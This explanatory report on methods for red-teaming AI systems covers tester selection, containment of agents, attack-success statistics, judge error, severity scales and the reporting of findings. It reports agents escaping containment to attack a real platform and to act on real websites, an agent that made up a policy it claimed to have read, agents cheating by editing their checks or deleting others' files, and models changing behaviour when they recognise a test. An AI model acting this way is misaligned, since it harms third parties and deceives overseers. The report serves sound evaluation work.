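Domain experts recognise dangerous answers that a layperson would miss. For a healthcare system, the Japan AI Safety Institute suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. Sinha and colleagues suggest psychologists or sociologists to test for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists to test whether a system gives help with weapons. Experts are scarce and expensive. Crowdworkers cost less and can make many more attempts, but they tend to drift towards easy targets. People from the communities a system may harm know which insults and misunderstandings occur in practice. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance of outside testers that Microsoft has set up, which includes universities and regional experts.

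Automated attackers are the fourth option. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, find that manual red-teaming is slow, costly and inconsistent, and favour combining automation with human oversight. They add that the attacks must suit the product. A success rate for a banking chatbot means little if the prompts have nothing to do with banking. The Japan AI Safety Institute is more wary of automated tools, because many of the successes the tools report are false and an expert has to check them. Tools that work through a stored list of attacks also can't invent one for a particular system, although AI agents given a goal and a strategy sometimes find attacks that experts had not considered.

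The instructions that testers receive may matter as much as who the testers are. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, guided testers' attacks without scripting them. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models, averaging about 16 turns each. For each conversation, a program generated instructions with up to five settings: the rule to break, how hard to push (low, medium or high), the kind of use to imitate, a topic that the tester chose and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target.

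The researchers then compared what testers had talked about in STAR and in two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at DEF CON. They also included conversations that real users had flagged because a Google system behaved badly. They took similar numbers of conversations from each source and sorted them into twenty topics. The table gives the share of each source's conversations for five of the topics, calculated from the published counts.

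| Topic | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | under 1% | 21% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | under 1% | 12% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | under 1% | 30% |

The STAR testers concentrated on stereotypes and medicine because they were instructed to. The method therefore gives organisers good control over what a team examines. Weidinger and colleagues also say that it covered topics more evenly than the other exercises, but they judged this by looking at a map of the conversations. Their comparison covers only topics, so it doesn't show which exercise found more failures.

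The last row is the most awkward for red teams because ordinary advice made up 30% of what users flagged but about 1% or less of each exercise. Users flag answers for various reasons, and many of the flagged answers were probably just unhelpful. Still, a team with access to user complaints should read them before writing its instructions.

STAR also examined whether testers should belong to the group under attack. The organisers assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members and half to outsiders, a comparison that other teams could copy with little extra effort. They also matched the people who judged the conversations to the group concerned, and report that this made the judgements more sensitive to harm. The choice of judges can therefore change the measured failure rate even if the model's answers stay the same.

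Conversations as long as STAR's seem to be unusual. Of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 worked on single-message attacks. A single-message test would miss a user who gets the reassuring answer on the fifth attempt. Twenty of the practitioners described red-teaming as a search through a huge space of prompts, and all 22 had a background in computer science. The researchers concluded that practitioners tend to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and who the user is. Most interviewees were academics and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence about how companies test their products.

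### The environment, the stopping rule and the records

The team can attack the live product, a staging copy that customers can't reach, or a development version. The live product has the real safeguards and monitoring, but an attack may slow it down for customers. If the product learns from its users, the attack prompts could also make it worse. A staging copy avoids both problems, though the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that test results may differ from those on the live product.

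Before the test, the red team tells the people who run connected systems about it and may ask them to switch off some alarms. This avoids a flood of false alerts, but the test then can't show whether staff would have noticed a real attack, which the guide lists among the things to report. A sensible compromise is to leave the alarms on for part of the exercise and tell only a few senior people. Those people need a way to distinguish the red team's traffic from a real attack during the exercise.

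An exercise needs one rule for stopping in an emergency and another for deciding when testing is complete. Under the Japanese guide, the team agrees in advance on "stop/go criteria" for emergencies, who must be told about a serious problem, and how to repair it. Testing can end after a fixed number of hours, which suits a search for failures, or after a fixed number of attempts, which suits measuring a failure rate. Either way, a report should give both the hours and the number of attempts, because an expert may make fifty attempts in a day and an automated attacker fifty thousand.

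A team can both explore and measure by splitting the exercise. It explores freely for a set number of hours, then picks the best attacks and runs each one unchanged a set number of times. The guide describes a similar order, in which testers first try general techniques to see which work, then build attacks for the particular system and run them on the whole system. However, the guide has testers keep adjusting the attacks in that last stage, so it can't also serve as a measurement.

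Records should include failed attempts as well as successful ones, with the system version, its settings, and the full text of every input and output. For manual testing, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends passing all traffic through a program that logs it. The main purpose of these records is to let someone repeat the attack after the developer has fixed the problem. One repeat is not enough to test the fix, because a model's answers vary. If an attack worked 10% of the time before the fix, a single repeat would fail 90% of the time even if the fix did nothing. The chance that an ineffective fix would pass every test falls below 5% only after 29 repeats.

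After the exercise, the red team closes its temporary accounts, restores any defences it relaxed, and then writes a report. Urgent findings should already have gone to the people who can act on them. The product's managers check the report for factual errors and write the final version, adding their view of the business impact. They could soften the findings at this stage, so the organisation should keep the red team's version too. In the last OWASP phase, as NeuralTrust describes it, the developer pairs each successful attack with a way of detecting it and adds the attack to the automatic tests for future versions. These tests will catch the return of an old fault but may well miss a slightly reworded attack.

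### Testing agents

Testing a chatbot means examining an answer or a conversation, but testing an agent means examining a whole task, including the tools the agent uses and what changes as a result. An agent can email a customer's medical details to the wrong person and still end with a polite and accurate message. Testers therefore have to build a small working environment, with files, calendars, databases and someone for the agent to talk to, and inspect its state at the end.

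In the third joint exercise run by an international network of government institutes, Singapore led the tests on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute says the exercise aimed to study the methods more than the models, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method could greatly alter the results.

Singapore and South Korea then ran a closer comparison, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). The agents did office and customer-service jobs such as setting up accounts for a new employee, handling a refund or summarising sales data. The test had no attacker, so it was not red-teaming in the strict sense, but a red team could add one to the same set-up. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions, some checking whether the agent had done the job and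 others whether it had kept sensitive data safe. Each institute built its own software for running the agents and ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models, for 660 runs in total.

| Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully correct and safe, Singapore | Fully correct and safe, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| B (larger, open weights) | 36% | 14% | 14% | 3% |
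| C (smaller, open weights) | 14% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but they reported very different rates of correct and safe task completion. If a regulator had required a rate of at least 30%, Model A would have passed in Singapore and failed badly in Korea. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their set-ups, including the software through which a model plans its work and uses tools, so agreeing on the scenarios was not enough to make the rates comparable.

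The Korean results for Model C are also easy to misread. The institutes marked a safety condition as not applicable if the agent never reached the relevant step, because an agent can't leak data in an email it never sends. In Korea, this happened for 82% of Model C's conditions. Model C passed 60% of the rest, the same share as the much more capable Model B. Anyone who saw only that percentage would think the two were equally safe, although Model C had mostly failed to do the work. The Korean institute also left out 41 of Model C's 110 runs because they exceeded the step limit.

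An agent's account of its actions is not reliable. One agent got an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy. It reported that it had read the policy, then made one up and followed it. Testers should therefore grade what the agent sent to its tools and what changed as a result.

In June the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) published a fuller report with 12 tasks and five kinds of risk instead of three, adding the use of more data than a task needs and the overstepping of access limits. According to TinyFish's *It did the job perfectly and leaked anyway*, a newsletter article about the report, two models handled one delivery enquiry fully correctly in every run, but no run was fully safe. The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 15% to 35% across the models at one institute, and from about 17% to 58% at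 the other.

### Keeping agents inside the test

The Singapore and Korean tests used simulated tools, so a leaked file reached no one. Other tests have affected real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

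The emergency steps in the Japanese guide deal mainly with damage that testers do to the system. An agent being tested may also damage things that belong to people who don't know about the test. A protocol for testing agents should therefore list what the agent may access and block everything else by default. Passwords used in the test should not work anywhere else, and the logs should be kept where the agent can't alter them. A named person should watch the run and have the authority to end it.

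The protocol also needs rules for when containment fails. Someone has to check for outside effects after every run, not just when an alarm goes off, and someone has to be responsible for notifying affected people by a deadline. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks teams to decide beforehand whether they will show only that an attack could succeed or carry it through. For agents, showing that it could succeed will usually be enough. For example, if an agent writes a harmful email and sends it to an imitation mail server, the testers know that the attack could succeed.

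### When a model recognises the test

Strict containment can make a test look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in use. In the network's earlier joint exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute saw agents assume that they were in an invented scenario. The test data was obviously fake, with phone numbers like 123-45678-9, addresses at example.com and websites that plainly ran on the tester's own machine. For the later tests, the two institutes replaced these with realistic details and modelled their imitation tools on real ones. They also had another language model play the user, which made the conversations more natural, although that model sometimes invented details and misled the agent.

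A model that recognises a test may look safer or less safe than it is. It might behave better because it expects someone to be checking, or it might be careless with medical records that it takes to be fake, in which case the test would overstate the risk. Testers can get a rough idea of the size of the effect by running the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. If the results differ, the model is responding to those signs. If they don't, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests, so matching results don't rule out a problem.

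If the team can see a model's written reasoning, it should also count how often that reasoning mentions being tested and report the count next to the failure rate. The count is only a minimum for how often the model suspects a test, because a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down, and no protocol yet solves this problem.

### The welfare of testers

Some testers spend their days prompting AI systems to produce hate speech, sexual abuse or instructions for suicide, and have to read the output. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to that of content moderation, and recommend limiting testers' exposure and providing recovery services. An ethics committee approved the STAR study, and its organisers built in rest breaks and ways to opt out. They also paid testers for the time they worked, at or above the local living wage, so that they had no reason to rush.

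Protecting testers can conflict with getting good results. Members of a targeted group may be the best judges of abuse aimed at it, but reading that abuse is also likely to hurt them most. They should be able to refuse a topic without losing pay or having to explain. If many refuse, the team will make fewer attempts on the worst material, so it should report how many people opted out of each topic. With automated attackers, people don't have to write the prompts, but they still have to read many of the answers.

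### A test plan for a health-information chatbot

The plan below is for an invented pharmacy chain that wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about symptoms and medicines.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to launch in May. A missed emergency blocks the launch until the developer has fixed the fault and the team has retested it. |
| Threat model | A worried customer who keeps asking until the answer is reassuring; a customer who leaves out an important fact; an employee who can edit the medicine leaflets the chatbot draws on. |
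| Risk scenarios | A customer stops a prescribed medicine, delays emergency care, or sees another customer's data. |
| Attack scenarios | Four for each risk, each a conversation of 10 to 15 turns. |
| Target and access | The whole product, through the customer's screen. Then the same conversations with the filters off. |
| Team | Two red-teamers from outside the product team, a doctor, a pharmacist and eight customers with long-term illnesses, three of whom speak English as a second language. |
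| Environment | A staging copy with invented patient records and no connection to email, bookings or the internet. |
| Length | 40 hours of free exploration. Then 12 fixed conversations, 60 times each with the filters on and 60 with them off (1,440 runs). |
| Emergency stop | Real patient data appears, or the chatbot reaches anything outside the copy. The test leader halts the run and phones the product's manager within the hour. |
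| Records | Version, settings, date, tester and full text of every conversation, including those with no failure. |
| Judging | Two pharmacists, who don't know whether the filters were on. |
| Welfare | Volunteers only for conversations about self-harm, at most two hours a day, with paid breaks and access to a counsellor. |
| Debrief | Close accounts, restore filters, agree fixes and owners within a week, repeat the failed conversations after the fixes. |

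The exercise includes the eight customers because they know how patients talk about their medicines. Someone who has taken blood-pressure tablets for ten years will say that she feels fine and is sick of the side effects, which is a harder test than asking outright whether it is safe to stop taking them.

Running each conversation 60 times is a compromise between cost and certainty. If a conversation produces no failures in 60 runs, the team can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 runs without a failure. The extra runs would probably be worth the cost for the scenarios about emergency care.

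In the fixed conversations, the customer's lines stay the same whatever the chatbot replies, so by the eighth turn they may no longer make sense. A language model playing the customer would respond more naturally, but it might invent symptoms, and then no two runs would test quite the same thing. The plan uses fixed lines because the pharmacy wants to repeat the test after each update and compare the results. The 40 hours of exploration partly make up for the fixed lines, because people can react to what the chatbot tells them.

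## Scoring red-team results and comparing systems

Suppose the pharmacy chain runs its twelve fixed conversations 60 times each with the filters on, and the two pharmacists find 36 failures in the 720 runs. The team could truthfully publish an attack success rate of 5%, 8% or 75%, depending on what it counts and which conversations failed.

### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of chances to succeed. Some teams count each attempt as a chance, while others count each goal the attacker has, such as getting the chatbot to endorse stopping a medicine. Each of the pharmacy's conversations pursues one goal. The table gives three versions of the rate, first if one conversation produced all 36 failures and then if nine conversations produced four each.

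| Version | Calculation | One conversation fails 36 times | Nine conversations fail 4 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all attempts | 5% | 5% |
| One-shot | Goals reached on a single try ÷ all goals | 5% on average | 5% on average |
| Best of 60 | Goals reached at least once in 60 tries ÷ all goals | 8% | 75% |

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading. It sounds like the share of attacks that work, but jailbreaking studies usually report the share of goals reached.

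If each attempt succeeds 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are much harder for an attacker than others. If one request in fifty always works and the other 49 never do, the per-attempt rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at every request succeed on only 2% of requests. Attempts also affect each other because testers reuse wordings that work and share them with others.

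Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the results, covers 4,508 contestants who sent 5.7 million messages. About 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 contestants (26%) ever succeeded. If everyone had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages, and each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded. Uneven effort probably explains part of the difference, because someone who gives up after ten messages would have a 75% chance of never succeeding. But the people who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, which suggests that they were more skilled or were reusing what worked.

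### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of a quantity in a population. The population is the set of goals an attacker might have, under stated conditions of access and effort, with a stated rule for what counts as success. Two rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate can sensibly be compared and each rate validly measures its own quantity. They draw an analogy with a medical trial, where it would make no sense to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.

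Huang and colleagues tested two ways of attacking Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the model's settings and samples many answers, and it succeeded on 89% of requests. GCG, which adds a computer-generated string of text to each request, succeeded on 31%. But GCG got one answer per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, from which another model picked the most promising for the judge. The figures therefore don't show that Generation Exploitation is the better method. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries per request, using the strings it produces before its final one.

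Chouldechova and colleagues then ran the same requests on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, taking 49 answers at each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at almost every setting. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, because many requests that almost never worked at low temperatures worked occasionally at higher ones. Much of the apparent effect of changing the settings therefore came from asking repeatedly.

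They got 83% on the smaller Llama 2 model by sending plain requests fifty times, which is close to the 88% that Chu and colleagues reported for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods, most of which scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges. Still, anyone who reports a best-of-many rate for a new attack should first show that the attack beats repeating a plain request.

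Another approach is to compare how much an attack costs. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Measuring cost avoids the need to agree on how many attempts to allow, since each attempt costs money. It also gives a company a better idea of which attackers to worry about. But the figure depends on the testers' skill, and an attacker with a better method might jailbreak the same model for less.

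### Judge error and how to correct for it

A judge can miss real failures and can flag acceptable answers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The rate a team observes mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

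true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a system's answers, the estimated true failure rate is (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the judge would flag 53 of the 59 real failures and 47 acceptable answers, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong.

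The correction also works for the earlier example, in which two systems each failed half the time but scored 46% and 60%. Those scores correspond to a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. The formula returns 50% for both systems when each is corrected with its own values, but using the same pair of values for both would leave a gap between them.

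A team has to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample, and small samples make the correction unreliable. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 comes from 100 acceptable answers, of which the judge wrongly flagged five. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be anything from 2% to 11%. At 2%, the corrected failure rate is about 9%. At 11%, the formula gives a negative number, which means false alarms alone could account for everything the judge flagged. A team that expects low failure rates should therefore devote much of its checking to acceptable answers.

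False alarms distort results more when a test counts a system as failing on a goal if the judge flags any one of many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, independently each time, a system that never fails will appear to fail on about 63% of goals after 100 tries at each. The team can guard against this by having a person read every answer the judge flags.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human review and found the judge highly effective at identifying cheating in unambiguous cases. The study tested coding agents on tasks where they could easily cheat, for example by editing the files that check their work.

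Chouldechova and colleagues collect several examples of judge errors from earlier work. Models that write longer answers tend to get lower attack success rates, possibly because judges make different mistakes on long answers. Model judges can also be biased towards their own output. Some attacks can score well because they make a model produce nonsense that common judges misclassify as compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues add that jailbreaking studies rarely assess a judge separately for each system under test, and almost never publish the results.

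### When human judges disagree

Teams normally check a model judge against human ratings, so disagreement among the raters limits how accurately they can measure the judge's error rates. Raw agreement can make human raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters read the same 200 answers and each flags 20 as failures, but only 10 of the flagged answers are the same. They agree on 180 answers, or 90%, yet the failure rate is 5% if a failure needs both flags and 15% if one flag is enough.

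Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for the agreement that chance would produce. Two raters who each flagged 10% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre.

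Some disagreements between raters come from carelessness or vague instructions, and a clearer rule will settle them. Others reflect real differences over what is harmful, especially for stereotypes and hate speech. A majority vote would hide disagreements like the one in the STAR study, where raters from the targeted group were more sensitive to harm. It seems better to publish the rates for each group of raters alongside the combined rate.

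The order in which raters read a conversation also affects their scores. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, scores conversations about hacking. Its graders rate the user's request before they read the model's answer. Otherwise the same request would look innocent after a harmless answer and malicious after a dangerous one.

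### How serious a failure is

An attack success rate counts a rude joke and working ransomware as one failure each. Severity scales are meant to distinguish them. Scale AI's graders give each conversation two scores, one for how harmful the request was and one for how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. The second score depends on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who gets working attack code still has to find a target, while a user who gets only an explanation of the attack also has to write the code.

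The two scores together classify a finding as critical, high or medium. A tool that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. The graders score the whole conversation, because an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking parts. They also ignore cover stories, so claiming to be a penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems) doesn't change a request's score.

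Other scales rate the jailbreak (the technique for getting past a model's safeguards) rather than the conversation it produced. They are based on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which computer-security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale on 30 June 2026, when it resumed sales of its Claude Fable 5 model after a suspension under US export controls. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the draft as a proposal for an industry-wide consensus framework.

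In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale rates a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The criteria in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* include how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how flexibly an attacker can reuse it.

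Rating the technique is useful for deciding what to fix. A wording that gets past the model's refusals on every topic is more urgent than a hundred answers that each needed a different trick, though the hundred answers would raise the attack success rate more. Rating the conversation is better for judging what a user could have done with the answer.

Every severity scale requires judgement, and raters can disagree about severity as they can about harm. Averaging the scores, with critical worth three points and medium worth one, also makes three medium findings count as much as one critical finding, which hardly anyone believes is right. Teams should publish the number of findings in each class.

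### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so Scale AI's graders also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. They write one topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This matters particularly in computer security, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers and, according to Oathout and colleagues, make up the overwhelming majority of those asking.

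Even a small rate of wrong refusals can affect many people. Suppose 100 of 10,000 security questions come from attackers, and a model refuses 99% of the attackers' questions and 5% of the rest. It refuses 99 questions from attackers and 495 from other people. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the attackers could have done with the answers and whether they could get the same help elsewhere.

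The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The extra weight is defensible because the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns, but the choice of weight can decide the ranking. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones loses to one that refuses 90% and answers 95% in a simple average, by 84.5 to 92.5. If refusals count three times as much, the first model wins by 91.75 to 91.25. Readers need both rates to apply their own weights.

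### Margins of error and repeated runs

AI 800-3, a NIST report by Keller and colleagues, addresses a confusion that affects both benchmarks and red-teaming. As the news site Executive Gov summarises it, benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. In red-teaming, the equivalents are the failure rate on the prompts tested and the failure rate on all similar requests. People usually want to know the second, which has a wider margin of error because another set of prompts might have been easier or harder.

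According to a summary by Future Ethics, the report criticises evaluators who calculate a confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) with a method that doesn't match the quantity they are estimating. Keller and colleagues tried their own method on 22 models and three benchmarks. It separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. Like NIST's AI 800-2 draft, the report is about benchmarks, so a red team has to adapt the advice, particularly if its testers change their attacks as they go.

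A team that runs 25 scenarios five times each gets less information than it would from 125 independent results. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent results by dividing the total number of results by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between repeats of the same scenario. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 125 runs give about as much information as 42 independent ones. Doubling the repeats to ten raises that number only to 45, whereas doubling the scenarios to 50 raises it to 83. Once a team has a few repeats of each scenario, it should usually spend its money on more scenarios.

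Repeats are still necessary. Without them, a team can't distinguish a scenario that always fails from one that failed by bad luck.

### What no failures can show

A team that sees no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The limit is the rate *p* at which *n* trials would produce no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p* this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A judge that misses some failures raises the limit, to about 3.3/*n* if it catches 90% of them.

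The rule applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent. None of the 72 scenarios, run ten times each, led to a successful attack, but an outside researcher's targeted attack later worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. If the 720 trials were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.4%. If repeats of a scenario always gave the same result, there would effectively be only 72 trials and the limit would be 4%. Both limits are far below 60% because the researcher's attack came from outside the population that the test sampled. More repeats of the same 72 scenarios would have lowered the limit without revealing the problem.

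### Scale AI's comparison on hacking requests

In September 2026 Scale AI gave six models the same 1,849 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A model judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, produced violations on 44% of the requests. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

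The prompts and the rule for violations were therefore the same for all six models. If the prompts were a random sample, the margin of error on the 44% would be about 2.3 percentage points either way. The gap between 44% and 16% is far too large to be due to chance, and the judge would have to apply the rule very differently from model to model to produce it. The study is good evidence that the open model gave much more help than the closed ones with requests of this kind.

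The study can't support a ranking of the best two models. A rate under 1% means at most 18 violations, and a judge that wrongly flagged 0.5% of acceptable answers would by itself produce about nine false ones. The study also provides little evidence about attackers who spread a request over a long conversation or use a model as a coding agent. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents.

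Anyone comparing open and closed models also has to decide what counts as the system. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services. It tests open models without any safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers) because a motivated attacker could run them that way. This is a sensible way to find out which model is most useful to an attacker. But it can't show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, since a closed model's score may depend heavily on the filters around it.

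### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan tests many models on the same sets of attacks and tasks. For chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a model's safeguards break on a single attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on chemical misuse and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 5.7%, about four times as high. If an attacker made 100 independent attempts, the chances of at least one success would be 76% and over 99%. The gap in single-attempt rates is therefore a poor guide to which model would stop a persistent attacker, and the ranking could reverse if one model has a few weak points that fail every time.

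Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them, but outsiders also can't check whether the items are really harmful. Such a check revealed the questions about dating apps among Chu and colleagues' prompts. Contestants supply many of the attacks, so a model may do well partly because its developer has already fixed weaknesses that earlier contests revealed.

The tracker also contains best-of-many rates. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in "94.3% of 15 attempts" by hiding instructions in material the model reads. The figure is probably the share of attack goals reached at least once in 15 tries. It can't be a simple count of successes, because 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the per-attempt rate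 would be about 17%. The 94.3% is not comparable with Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7%, because the two rates come from different attacks and different numbers of tries.

Another of Gray Swan's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using. The test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Scores run from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

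The test clearly separates the models at the two ends of the ranking. It separates adjacent models near the top much less reliably, since a model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Cheating rates vary widely between tests, partly because testers use different denominators. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 runs of hacking exercises by 22 models and compared the results with earlier checks by NIST and the Meerkat study. The table adds results from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 models, and a METR figure that appears in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

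| Test | Cheating rate | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% | Logs of hacking exercises |
| Meerkat study | 3.4% | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis | 37.1% | Successful runs, with no instruction against cheating |
| METR | About 80% | Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 on one early set of tasks |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% to 13.9% | Multi-step tasks with tools, by model |
| Gray Swan | 0.8% to 62.8% | Runs averaged over 25 scenarios, by model |

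In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37% of passes, or about 15% of all runs, came from cheating. The strictest instruction not to cheat cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under instructions of this kind. Anyone choosing an agent would do better to compare models within one of these tests than across tests, and better still to repeat the test with their own tasks and instructions.

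### MLCommons AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium, builds the AILuminate benchmarks. Its first full safety benchmark, from December 2024, tested every chatbot on the same hidden prompts and graded each from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparing its rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference system. A high grade is evidence that a chatbot gives fewer unsafe answers than the reference system on those prompts, but it doesn't show how well the chatbot would resist someone trying to get around its safeguards.

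A separate AILuminate benchmark for jailbreaks is meant to answer that question. MLCommons called version 0.5 a draft for validating the method. It promised that version 1.0, which it hoped to release in early 2026, would be more reliable and allow better comparisons between systems, and it planned to calibrate the judge and reduce its errors. In February MLCommons (2026) published version 0.7 and was still inviting people to contribute jailbreak techniques for later releases. Each new technique changes the set of attacks, so a system's scores on two versions are comparable only if MLCommons reruns the older attacks separately.

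## Reporting findings and letting outsiders test

If the pharmacy chain reports only that its chatbot failed in 36 of 720 runs, readers can't tell what risk customers face, because the team may have tested with the filters off and the developer may have fixed the fault since. The table lists what a red-team report should contain, with invented entries for the case where nine conversations failed four times each.

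| Item | Entry for the pharmacy's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Version | Model, system prompt and filters as they stood on 3 March |
| Access | The customer's screen, with no view of the system prompt |
| Safeguards | Filters on for 720 runs and off for another 720 |
| Effort | 40 hours of exploration by 12 people, then 12 conversations, 60 times each way |
| Scoring rule | A failure is a reply that could lead a customer to stop a prescribed medicine or delay emergency care, or that reveals another customer's data. Two pharmacists judge. |
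| Failures | 36 with the filters on, four in each of nine conversations |
| Fixes | New instructions on stopping medicines, added on 20 March |
| Retest | The same nine conversations, 60 runs each: 2 failures in 540 |

In the retest, the failure rate on those nine conversations fell from 6.7% to 0.4%. Without the retest, a reader would know only that the developer had changed something. The report should also cover whether the chatbot now refuses ordinary questions about medicines more often.

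### STREAM

The most developed guide to reporting AI tests is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote for benchmarks of a model's ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. They call it a standard, but no standards body has approved it. It has 28 criteria in six domains, and they revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society.

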